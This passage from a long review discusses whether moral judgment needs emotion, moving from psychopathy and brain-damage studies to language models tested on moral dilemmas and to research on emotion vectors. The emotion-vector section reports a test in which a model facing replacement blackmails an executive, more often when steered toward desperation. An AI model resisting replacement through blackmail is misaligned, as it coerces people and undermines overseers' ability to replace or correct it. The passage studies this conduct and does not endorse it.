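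People who are easily disgusted do judge more harshly. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, an analysis of data from 72,443 people, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.23, or about 5% of the variation in verdicts, far more than in the experiments. But strictness may lead to disgust. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may pay more attention to other people's body odour and dogs' mess, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism could also contribute to both disgust and harsh judgment.

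These experiments barely weaken the evidence from brain damage. A bad smell is irrelevant to whether bribery is wrong, so a sensible person should ignore it, but the horror of pushing someone off a bridge is a response to the act itself. Landy and Goodwin accept that feelings they didn't measure, such as anger at the culprit, could be the main influence on moral judgment. The disgust experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that any unpleasant feeling makes people more moralistic, but only weak evidence against the idea that emotions about an act help people judge it.

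### The developmental claim

The best evidence for the developmental claim is still that people whose vmPFC was damaged in childhood accept selfish harms more readily than people who suffered the damage as adults. But the groups were tiny, and early damage may impair learning from consequences as well as emotion.

The claim that we need emotion only to acquire moral judgment predicts that adults with vmPFC damage will go on judging normally. They mostly do, except about high-conflict sacrifices and failed murders. Someone who holds this claim has to explain these exceptions, most easily by also accepting a limited causal claim.

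Rationalists can accept the developmental claim too. May points out that children have to start learning about right and wrong before they can follow an argument, and that they can't pay attention to everything. An emotional reaction to a crying child directs their attention to what matters. On this account, emotion helps children learn morality, but adults can make moral judgments without it. Nichols gives emotion a larger role, as what makes a rule seem moral.

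If May is right, a child who doesn't react emotionally should still be able to learn right from wrong if a patient parent points out what matters. Parenting that encourages empathy did not make children with psychopathic traits better behaved, which counts slightly against this prediction. But the researchers studied the children's behaviour, and the children may have learned what was wrong and done it anyway.

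Studies of psychopaths support the developmental claim less than philosophers once thought. Sackris notes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of the ten psychopaths in Blair's first study failed to draw the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs that the other offenders drew. Later studies found smaller differences or none. When offenders were asked to sort acts into these two kinds, those who scored high on the affective traits of psychopathy made more mistakes, but May points out that those who scored high on its antisocial traits did too. Their mistakes may therefore have had less to do with emotion than Blair's theory suggests.

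To refute the developmental claim, researchers would need someone who never had the emotion and still judges well. JP comes closest, but his doctors didn't test him. Autistic people don't qualify, because most of them seem to respond to other people's distress once they notice it. Most psychopaths may not qualify either if they have some affective empathy, since a defender of the claim can say that a little is enough to learn from. Unless the defender also says how much is enough, that reply would rule out almost any counterexample.

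### Selective citation

Blair's first study has been cited far more often than his second study of adults or his study of children, neither of which fully replicated its result. According to Larsen, the first study had 1,723 citations by May 2019, compared with 346 for the second study of adults and 163 for the study of children.

In 2017 Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued that several philosophers had misread or simplified research on psychopathy to support their conclusions about whether psychopaths are morally responsible. They discussed case studies, the moral/conventional task, and experiments on fear and on recognising faces. When the philosopher Walter Glannon replied with evidence from brain scans, they said he had repeated the mistake by citing only evidence that suited his position.

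Their complaint is fair, but critics of the old view can be selective too. Sackris writes that attempts to replicate Blair's result "have failed without exception". But one study he lists, by Cima's team, used sacrificial dilemmas instead of Blair's task. In another, children with psychopathic tendencies did distinguish less between the two kinds of wrong when they had to imagine there was no rule. Dolan and Fullam called their own study a partial replication. It is more accurate to call the difference small and unreliable.

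### Weak emotion instead of none

Larsen thinks that critics have drawn the wrong conclusion from these disappointing results. Both sides assumed that if psychopaths have an emotional disorder and moral judgment depends on emotion, psychopaths can't make moral judgments. This follows only if they have no emotions, and they plainly have some. Unlike psychopaths, people who lose nearly all feeling after a brain injury may stop speaking or moving because nothing seems worth doing. Larsen compares psychopaths to people with poor eyesight rather than to blind people.

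Larsen distinguishes two parts of a moral judgment, whether we approve or disapprove and how strongly. On his account, someone with weak emotions would still feel worse about murder than about chatting in class. Such a person should call murder wrong and tell the two kinds of wrong apart, but feel less strongly about both. Larsen therefore says sentimentalists should have predicted that Cima's psychopaths would answer dilemmas normally.

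The same reasoning can explain why someone whose emotions are all weak gives normal answers to difficult dilemmas. If a typical person's aversion to pushing a stranger has a strength of 6 and their concern for the five people has a strength of 4, they won't push. If both are half as strong in a psychopath, they become 3 and 2, and he still won't push. His answer would change only if the aversion shrank more than the concern, as may happen after vmPFC damage.

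Differences in strength of feeling are hard to measure. Gus feels half as bad as other people about every kind of wrong. If a researcher asks him to rate crimes from 1 to 10, he may still give murder a 10 because it is the worst thing he can think of, and his ratings will look normal. Larsen suggests asking which wrongs should be illegal. Most people think it is wrong to put blue ink in someone's shampoo, but not that it should be illegal. If people want to ban something only when they feel strongly enough about it, Gus should want to ban fewer things than they do.

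Larsen wrote that nobody had tested his prediction directly, and existing results are mixed. As he would expect, the juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits distinguished moral from social violations but rated the moral ones as less serious. Contrary to his prediction, the psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin condemned failed murders as strongly as other prisoners did.

His proposal would also deprive Nichols and Prinz of what they took to be their best clinical evidence. If sentimentalists predict that psychopaths will answer most questions normally, then normal answers don't refute sentimentalism, but they don't support it either, because rationalists predict the same. A further difficulty is that Larsen's later review found little evidence that people with high checklist scores have even a mild lack of empathy.

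One possible answer is that the checklist picks out the wrong people. In *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment*, Larsen (2018) compares the problem with research on depression, where researchers may exclude grieving people because their sadness is a normal reaction. He proposes that psychopathy researchers also exclude people who meet the checklist's threshold but don't fit the theory under test. This could make studies much more informative, but if researchers excluded every man who made normal moral judgments, the rest would be bound to make abnormal ones. Choosing participants by their emotional responses would avoid this.

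### Is moral judgment one capacity?

All of these arguments depend on who counts as making a moral judgment. In *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, Kumar (2015) proposes an answer that doesn't mention emotion. He argues that when people judge an act morally wrong, they think of its wrongness as serious, general, independent of authority and objective.

Kumar argued in 2016 that psychopaths have only part of the capacity for moral judgment. If so, whether they make moral judgments is not a yes-or-no question. Because their judgments wouldn't be fully moral, psychopaths would not be clear counterexamples to motivational internalism, and they couldn't show that people judge perfectly well without emotion. Kumar rejects internalism anyway, because he thinks it can't explain what is wrong with psychopaths' moral judgment.

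The proposal threatens the constitutive claim more than this suggests, because it lets researchers recognise a moral judgment without first checking whether the person feels anything. If someone without guilt or anger consistently thought of cruelty in all four ways, he would be making a moral judgment by Kumar's criterion. Prinz would have to reject the criterion for a reason other than the man's lack of feeling. He might cite the many ordinary people who thought abusing military trainees was acceptable if the Pentagon permitted it, since their judgments seem to lack one of the four features.

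Sackris doubts that moral judgments share anything that sets them apart from other judgments. He cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, who looked for a feature common to all moral judgments and found none. He also cites brain research suggesting that people use the same general systems to judge moral and other matters. If there is no separate moral faculty, he argues, psychopaths can't have a broken one while the rest of their judgment works normally. Nor would a general lack of emotion explain a purely moral problem, because someone who felt very little should also have trouble deciding what to eat or wear.

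But an impairment can be mainly moral even if no part of the brain deals only with morality. A man who loses his sense of smell becomes a worse cook but remains just as good an accountant, although nobody has a special faculty for cooking. Blair's theory assumes only a weak response to other people's distress, which would affect judging cruelty much more than choosing a shirt.

Sackris accepts that emotion may be necessary for every kind of judgment. Damasio's patients fit this idea quite well, since they made bad choices at cards and in business as well as giving odd answers to sacrificial dilemmas. If so, the causal claim is true of moral judgment, but only as it is true of other judgments, such as where to invest. That would disappoint sentimentalists who think that emotion makes a judgment moral. It would also be awkward for rationalists, who would have to accept that emotion is necessary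 for the practical reasoning they wanted to contrast with it.

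## Language models given the moral psychologists' tests, 2023 to 2026

Someone who judged well without ever having felt a moral emotion would refute the developmental claim, but researchers have found no such person. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might be a counterexample if it has no feelings. Since 2023, researchers have given models many of the tests that psychologists designed for people.

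A model learns to produce moral verdicts in two stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. The model then writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). Writers call kicking a dog cruel far more often than they call it kind, so the model usually will too. In the second stage, developers adjust the model to give answers that people rate highly or that fit a set of written principles. People with ordinary feelings wrote the text and rated the answers, so human emotion may have shaped the verdicts even if the model has none.

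### High-minded explanations

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues gave language models a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Respondents read a dilemma, then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. GPT-3 scored no better than chance, while GPT-4 scored as high on postconventional reasoning as a typical graduate student. However, the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites research in which such scores fell substantially when the language or the prompt changed.

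Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had 13 models explain their answers to six dilemmas. Other language models rated nearly all of the more than 600 answers as postconventional, a level that most people never reach, and small models scored as high as large ones. Some models also gave a justification that didn't fit the option they chose. Kasat suspects that the second stage of training teaches models to sound morally mature. However, the models that did the scoring may overrate answers that mention principles.

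Kohlberg's interview was a poor test of articulate psychopaths, and it is even less informative about a language model trained to write answers that people like.

In 2024 Eyal Aharoni, who had earlier asked offenders to sort moral from conventional wrongs, had people rate moral explanations by humans and by GPT-4 without telling them which was which. According to Schröder and colleagues' summary, people found GPT-4's explanations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent, but could still tell which were GPT-4's because they engaged less with the emotions involved. The study did not test whether GPT-4 would give sensible verdicts on other cases.

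### Sacrificing one to save several

Models can reproduce the difference in how people judge the switch and footbridge cases. *A moral Turing test* gave Greene's scenarios to two old GPT-3.5 models and reports that the models, like people, approved impersonal sacrifices more readily than personal ones. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study that generated new dilemmas the models couldn't have read before. GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, as people do. Greene attributed the human pattern to horror at pushing someone, but a model could learn the same pattern from what people have written about such cases.

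It is less clear how many sacrifices models accept overall. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that newer versions of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian answers to the two most famous dilemmas. But *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which used more realistic cases, found that models usually recommended doing nothing.

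Their first experiment compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the experiment used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine choices between self-interest and the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

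404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people. In problems like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

The models also tended to say "no". A consistent adviser shouldn't give contradictory answers when asked whether it would be wrong to leave a meeting to help your roommate and whether it would be wrong not to leave. When the researchers reversed questions in this way, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

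Patients with vmPFC damage differ from healthy people in the opposite direction, approving more sacrifices. If a lack of emotion affected models as it seems to affect these patients, the models should have been more willing to act. But Cheung and colleagues used different dilemmas from the Iowa researchers, and many of the ones Cheung's group used didn't involve killing anyone with your own hands.

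The four language models favoured inaction even when no rule forbade acting. In the terms of the CNI model, this looks more like a general preference for inaction than sensitivity to norms, so their reluctance to act also need not resemble an aversion to harm.

The best evidence about the cause comes from three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. Presumably all three have the same feelings or lack of them, so a lack of feeling can't explain why only the chatbot showed the biases, but the training that made it a chatbot probably does.

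### Newer models and the word "no"

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put it down if you ask, and the question is whether you will ask. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so they seem to care more about not intervening than about what happens to the deer.

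The share of pairs in which a model answered "no" twice ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the large one. GPT-4o was also one of the four models Cheung and colleagues tested, so how biased a model looks depends a lot on the test. Lee and colleagues didn't test any people. They deliberately kept scenarios that had divided a panel of simulated philosophers, which raised the rates.

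A bigger problem is that "no" always means inaction in these questions, so a model that says "no" to everything would always appear to prefer inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated some of these causes by asking ten models both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", changing the order of the possible answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with letters. Nearly all of the 20 dilemmas came from materials Cheung and colleagues had used.

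On Huang's scale, a model scores 0 if the wording makes no difference and −1 if it says "no" to both questions every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered at once, mostly because it favoured the word "no". When it wrote out its reasoning first, its score moved 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of any kind when it reasoned at length, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". The tendency to say "no" is therefore not a fixed feature of language models.

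Some of these effects also depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to favour the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter stood for it, with a score of 0.42. When Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the score fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and the effect was no longer reliable. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

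The models do have some stable verdicts. When Huang let them state a decision in their own words, they took a clear side 97.5% of the time, and these decisions agreed well with their ratings on a numerical scale (a typical correlation of 0.87). Forcing a model to answer in one word seems to cause much of the inconsistency.

Huang's study wasn't designed to compare models with people, so it doesn't settle whether these newer models still favour inaction more than people do. By the end of 2026, companies had also released stronger models than these.

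### Harmless taboo acts

Psychologists sometimes ask about acts that are taboo but hurt nobody, such as eating a pet that has died. People often condemn these acts without being able to say who was harmed, and some psychologists take this as a sign that the verdict comes from a feeling. The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave stories of this kind to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models' verdicts were similar to people's but slightly more lenient. Their judgments of how wrong an act was depended on their answers about how much it would bother them, not on their judgments of how harmful it was.

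These ratings don't show that anything bothered the models. They were trained on many texts in which people called acts both disgusting and wrong, and could have learned to give high ratings for both. A model's denial that it has feelings is equally weak evidence about whether it has them. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes declined to answer a dilemma, saying that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences, but they chose an answer when the researchers told them to.

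In a second experiment, GPT-5 worked as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped users do them. Helping with an act one condemns doesn't have to mean knowing right from wrong but not caring, as psychopaths are said to do. A bookseller can find a novel disgusting and still sell it because she doesn't think it is her place to stop a customer from reading it. GPT-5 always refused in a comparison case where the user openly meant harm, so it didn't simply ignore its own verdicts.

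### When one word reverses the meaning

A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them on individual acts. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two models, including GPT-4o, with 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations. For example, if people rate four acts at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's ratings is twice as extreme.

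Schröder and colleagues tested whether models follow the meaning of a story or its wording. They took 30 scenarios from earlier research, in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and changed a few words in each so that the act became better or worse. Then 374 Americans and four models rated either the old or the new acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). These are some of the average ratings:

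| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.2 | −1.6 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original acts and at 0.46 to 0.64 for the new ones. Between the two versions, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 for Llama 3.1.

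Some of the new acts are absurd, such as stopping your wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens, and people disagreed widely about them. A model might also treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions said that strange words were not errors. Neither problem explains the result for the prisoners, because both versions of that story make sense. But GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and Schröder and colleagues accept that larger models confuse opposites less often. The result is good evidence that a model can make serious mistakes despite a near-perfect correlation on familiar stories, but only weak evidence that current models make the same mistakes.

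### Emotional words in the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to 4,678 everyday situations that people disagree about. In one situation, the narrator is buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. In the altered versions, the narrator does this "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7, and four people rated 100 of the situations.

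| | Change after a positive emotion | Change after a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The small models' ratings changed most, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Saim and Jiang suggest that models learn links between emotional words and moral verdicts from human-written training text.

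The experiment resembles those in which psychologists disgusted people with a bad smell, but here the emotion belongs to the person in the story, not the judge, so it can be relevant to the judgment. Someone who feels remorse at least sees a reason against what he is doing, and remorse did make the models more lenient, although it is a negative emotion. A change in rating therefore isn't always a mistake, and it isn't a sign that the model felt anything.

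The comparison with people is also weak. The four annotators varied a lot, with one rating acts 0.26 points lower after a negative emotion and another 0.85 points higher. Each annotator rated all three versions, so they could keep their answers consistent, while the models rated each version separately.

### Tests the models may have read

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 66 used a fixed set of cases. Newer models' training data may include these cases and the usual answers. A model that gives the normal verdict on the footbridge case may then be doing what Ben could do if he had memorised a list of the acts people condemn.

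Failures on familiar cases are easier to interpret than successes. If a model gives contradictory answers to a dilemma that probably appeared hundreds of times in its training data, prior exposure can't explain the contradiction. A correct answer shows only that the model can produce the right verdict for that case.

Testing models on new cases sometimes changes the result. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally did better than non-experts on published stories, with GPT-4o ahead on four of five measures of moral competence. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. The published stories had apparently made the task easier by mentioning little except the morally important facts. Nearly all the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey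 used stories of that kind.

The same concern applies to Blair's task and to stories about accidents, since psychologists have published both the stories and the expected answers for decades. A model could learn that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and that talking in class is wrong only if the teacher forbids it, without connecting either verdict to a victim. An experimenter could test this by describing a school where the teacher allows talking but one pupil has an illness that makes other people's voices painful to him. If the model relies on the familiar wording, its answer should be that talking is fine, but if it takes account of the victim, its answer should be that talking is still wrong. For accidents, the experimenter could describe someone who kills a person by pouring from a container marked "poison" after a chemist wrongly told her that it held sugar. A model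 that relies on the label should classify this as a deliberate killing, although she meant no harm.

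## Whether verdicts without feeling resemble competent or impaired judgment

People who think morality needs feeling could still worry about a model that passed every test of this kind. In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that robots without emotions could at most follow rules, and that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous. But he also thought engineers might one day build robots that convincingly appear to have emotions. This troubled him less than it might have, because people also judge one another's morality by appearances.

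Journalists have since made the comparison with psychopaths popular, and Nerantzi (2025) examines it in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*. She argues that AI agents and psychopaths are both "amoral yet rational": they lack guilt and compassion but choose effective means to their goals. The psychopath she has in mind is callous but careful, and more likely to work in finance than to be in prison. The AI agent she describes pursues whatever goal people give it, and might blackmail an opponent to win at chess.

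### The argument from psychopathy

The argument behind the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Psychopaths lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion.
2. Because they lack these emotions, they judge right and wrong badly and harm people.
3. AI systems also lack moral emotions.
4. So AI systems will also judge badly and harm people.

Premise 1 is too strong, since people high in psychopathy usually have some concern for others. Premise 2 combines a claim about verdicts with a much safer claim about conduct. For the claim about verdicts, Nerantzi relies on Blair's research and says that psychopaths treat hitting a child as a matter of etiquette. But the psychopaths in Blair's first study did the reverse and condemned talking in class as they condemned hitting. They were also violent offenders, not the careful people she compares with AI. Later studies found small differences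 between psychopaths and others, or none.

If an AI system did resemble a psychopath, we should therefore expect it to give mostly normal verdicts but behave badly, so testing its verdicts would be a poor way to find out whether it was safe.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because how dangerous a lack of emotion is depends on the agent's goals. A psychopath who robs someone feels no pity, but he also wants the money. An AI system that has no feelings and only translates documents has no desire for money for pity to restrain. It becomes dangerous if, like the chess player, it has a goal that harming people would serve.

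Nerantzi accepts that AI systems and psychopaths differ in many ways. She compares them mainly to test whether people assign responsibility consistently. She argues that if we refuse to blame a machine because it has no moral emotions, we have a reason to reconsider blaming psychopaths. The challenge is fair, but it applies only to psychopaths who really lack these emotions.

### Comparisons with the other groups

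An affectless system is an AI system that, by assumption, has no feelings. It resembles each of the human groups in some ways:

| | What is missing | Since when | What they want | Verdicts | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic offenders | Some concern for others, probably some guilt and fear | Childhood | Often their own gain | Nearly normal | Often harmful |
| Adults with vmPFC damage | Much of their social emotion | The injury | Probably much the same as before | Normal, except about some sacrifices and failed murders | Unwise and unreliable, seldom violent |
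| Autistic people | Some ease in reading others, but usually not feeling | Early childhood | Varied, often to do what is right | Nearly normal, but harsher about accidents in one study | Often conscientious |
| People with alexithymia | Awareness of their own feelings, sometimes strength of feeling | Varies | Varied | Slightly more accepting of some sacrifices | Little studied |
| Affectless system | All feeling | Always | Whatever aims its training produced, if any | Depend on the system and the question | Depends on its training and instructions |

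The patient EVR learned right from wrong while his emotions were normal, and a language model learns from people whose emotions were mostly normal too. That is a good reason to expect the model to judge most cases normally. But EVR learned from his own feelings, including ones he never told anyone about, while a model can learn only from what people express. The comparison would also lead us to expect language models to be more willing to act than people, but several were more reluctant.

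People with vmPFC damage from early childhood may seem closer to an affectless system, because they had little chance to learn from normal emotions. They accept selfish harms more readily than other people do, but they still want things for themselves, and those harms would have benefited them.

Some autistic adults may reach normal verdicts by applying learned rules where other people consult their feelings, and a model might do something similar. The comparison applies only to this use of rules, because most autistic people do feel for others.

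A system without feelings would have almost the reverse of alexithymia, because it could describe every feeling but have none. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed as a psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Much of that description would also fit a language model's knowledge of emotion, though a prisoner's account of himself is weak evidence that he felt nothing.

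The closest match to a language model is probably Prinz's imaginary Mary, who knows morality only from philosophy books. A language model is also trained on many accounts of what cruelty does to people, so its training data contain far better evidence than Mary's books about which acts people condemn and why. Prinz would presumably still say that the model, like Mary, has no moral beliefs of its own.

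### Three standards of competence

Whether a system without feeling could judge competently depends on how demanding the standard of competence is. By the least demanding standard, its verdicts need only match those of most people. Psychopaths and vmPFC patients nearly meet this standard, so a system that resembled them would do fairly well.

Matching people's verdicts is a poor standard, though. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A program that matched the opinions of a slave-owning society would approve of slavery. Snoswell and colleagues note that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so an unusual verdict isn't always wrong.

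A better standard is whether the system responds to the right reasons in new cases. Suppose a care home asks an AI system whether to move a resident called Walter to another room. His file lists the new carpet, the lower rent, the parking and, on page six, that he is blind and finds his way around his present room by touch. A competent judge would identify his blindness as relevant, give it enough weight, explain why it matters and reach a verdict that reflects it. She would also ask whether anyone had consulted Walter. Kilov and colleagues tested these five abilities.

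A lack of feeling could matter here if pity makes people notice that Walter is blind. The clinical studies offer little guidance on this because they mostly used short stories with few irrelevant details. The models that did worse than people on Kilov and colleagues' cluttered stories are now old, and they may simply have handled irrelevant details badly. If missing emotion were the cause, a model should overlook facts about suffering more often than equally well-hidden facts about money.

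In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) concludes that existing AI systems lack moral understanding and don't properly respond to moral reasons. This isn't because they lack feelings, since Semler also argues that a moral agent doesn't need to be conscious. On this view, a future system could respond to moral reasons without feeling anything, although its lack of consciousness would still keep it from filling some roles in a moral community. Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, so its judgment of existing systems applies to much weaker models than today's.

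The most demanding standard also requires the judge to be moved by the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and say language models are much better at the first. The comparison with psychopaths is most useful here, because psychopaths also seem to judge better than they behave. But ordinary people also do things they think are wrong. To resemble the psychopath in philosophers' arguments, a system would have to be completely indifferent to its own verdicts.

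If being moved by a verdict means feeling a pull towards doing the right thing, a system without feelings cannot be moved, by definition. If it means only that the verdict reliably affects what the system does, a system could qualify by refusing a request because it judged the request to be cruel. GPT-5 refused to help users who openly meant harm, which suggests some connection between verdict and action. However, training could have taught it to condemn such requests and to refuse them as two separate habits.

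### What training on text might leave out

Nerantzi, following the philosopher Carissa Véliz, says that nobody can understand what it means to harm someone without having experienced pain. Suppose a nurse, Yusuf, has never had a migraine. He has learned from textbooks and patients that light and noise make migraines worse, so he dims the lamps and lowers his voice. Then the hospital installs ceiling fans that make the light flicker slightly. A colleague who gets migraines winces as soon as she imagines lying under the fans, but Yusuf has to work out that the flicker will be a problem.

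This example suggests that feeling might let someone react in a new way to something nobody has described, which a record of how people have reacted before can't supply. If moral judgment often depends on such new reactions, a system trained only on text should do worse as cases become less familiar.

But Yusuf can work out the problem with the fans, or ask his patients. The philosopher Heidi Maibom, whom Nerantzi cites, argues that people can reach deep moral understanding by routes other than empathy. The colleague's own reaction might also mislead her if her migraines differ from her patients'. If Yusuf notices as many problems as she does, in as many new situations, his judgment is as good as hers. Someone could still say that he doesn't really know why migraines are bad, but that gap in his experience would not affect his decisions.

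Some people would prefer to give AI systems something like feelings. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports that preventing sociopathic behaviour may require giving AI a sense of personal vulnerability. Presumably a system that could be harmed would be more likely to care about harm to others. But psychopaths can be harmed too, and this doesn't make them kind. Such a system would also have a reason to protect itself at other people's expense.

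### Emotion vectors

Research on the inner workings of language models has made it less obvious that they have nothing like emotions. In 2025 Wang and colleagues examined which parts of models produce emotional language. The most detailed study so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

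Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers calculated a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations for its stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions. For example, if there were only two numbers, averaging 5 and 2 in the stories about desperation but 3 and 2 across all the emotions, the "desperate" vector would be (2, 0).

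Researchers can then measure how active a vector is when the model reads something else. The vectors seem to respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the dose, even though only a number in the message was different.

Researchers can also add or subtract a vector while the model is writing, which they call steering. In one test, the model played an assistant with access to a company's emails. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it blackmailed him:

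| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering the model away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Without steering, it usually expressed some ethical concern even when it went ahead with the blackmail. This is a little like the finding that psychopaths with low anxiety accepted more personal sacrifices than those with high anxiety.

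These results count against the idea that adding emotion would make AI systems behave better in general. Desperation made the model behave worse, while nervousness seems to have restrained it. A proposal to improve a "psychopathic" machine by adding emotions therefore needs to specify which emotions to add.

The vectors also complicate rationalists' use of a language model as an example of moral judgment without emotion. If emotion vectors help produce the model's moral verdicts, a sentimentalist who thinks what matters is what emotions do, whether or not anyone feels them, can say that the model's judgment does involve emotion. The blackmail test doesn't show that the vectors help produce those verdicts, because it measured conduct rather than moral judgment. A more direct test would be to reduce the "guilty" and "compassionate" vectors and see whether the model approves more high-conflict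 sacrifices, as vmPFC patients do.

### Representing an emotion and feeling it

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't show that the model feels anything. The model uses the same vectors for its own character, for the user and for people in stories. A novelist has to represent a sailor's terror to decide what he does next, but she needn't be afraid herself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that evidence of a system's own emotions would have to reflect its own history and circumstances, not just the emotional concepts in human writing.

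The vectors also change quickly, mostly following whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers accept that their method could have missed more lasting states.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that an emotion doesn't require a body or even a conscious feeling, but has to reorganise how someone processes information. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They argue that the vectors only change what the model writes, because it goes through the same fixed steps for every word. This argument is hasty, since what a model attends to at each step depends on its activations. But Goldenberg and Gross are right that the Anthropic study doesn't demonstrate a lasting change in attention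 or motivation.

It is also unclear how specific such vectors are to emotion. Khan, Ather and colleagues (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026) removed the activations associated with eight emotions from two small models. This reduced the models' ability to tell positive tweets from negative ones by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random changes of similar size did. They note that the removed activations may carry general information about whether a text is positive, so the result doesn't establish a mechanism specific to emotion.

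*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changes the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Such models are tiny by current standards and can barely hold a conversation. If having an emotion vector that affects behaviour were enough for feeling, these models would have feelings too, which few people would accept.

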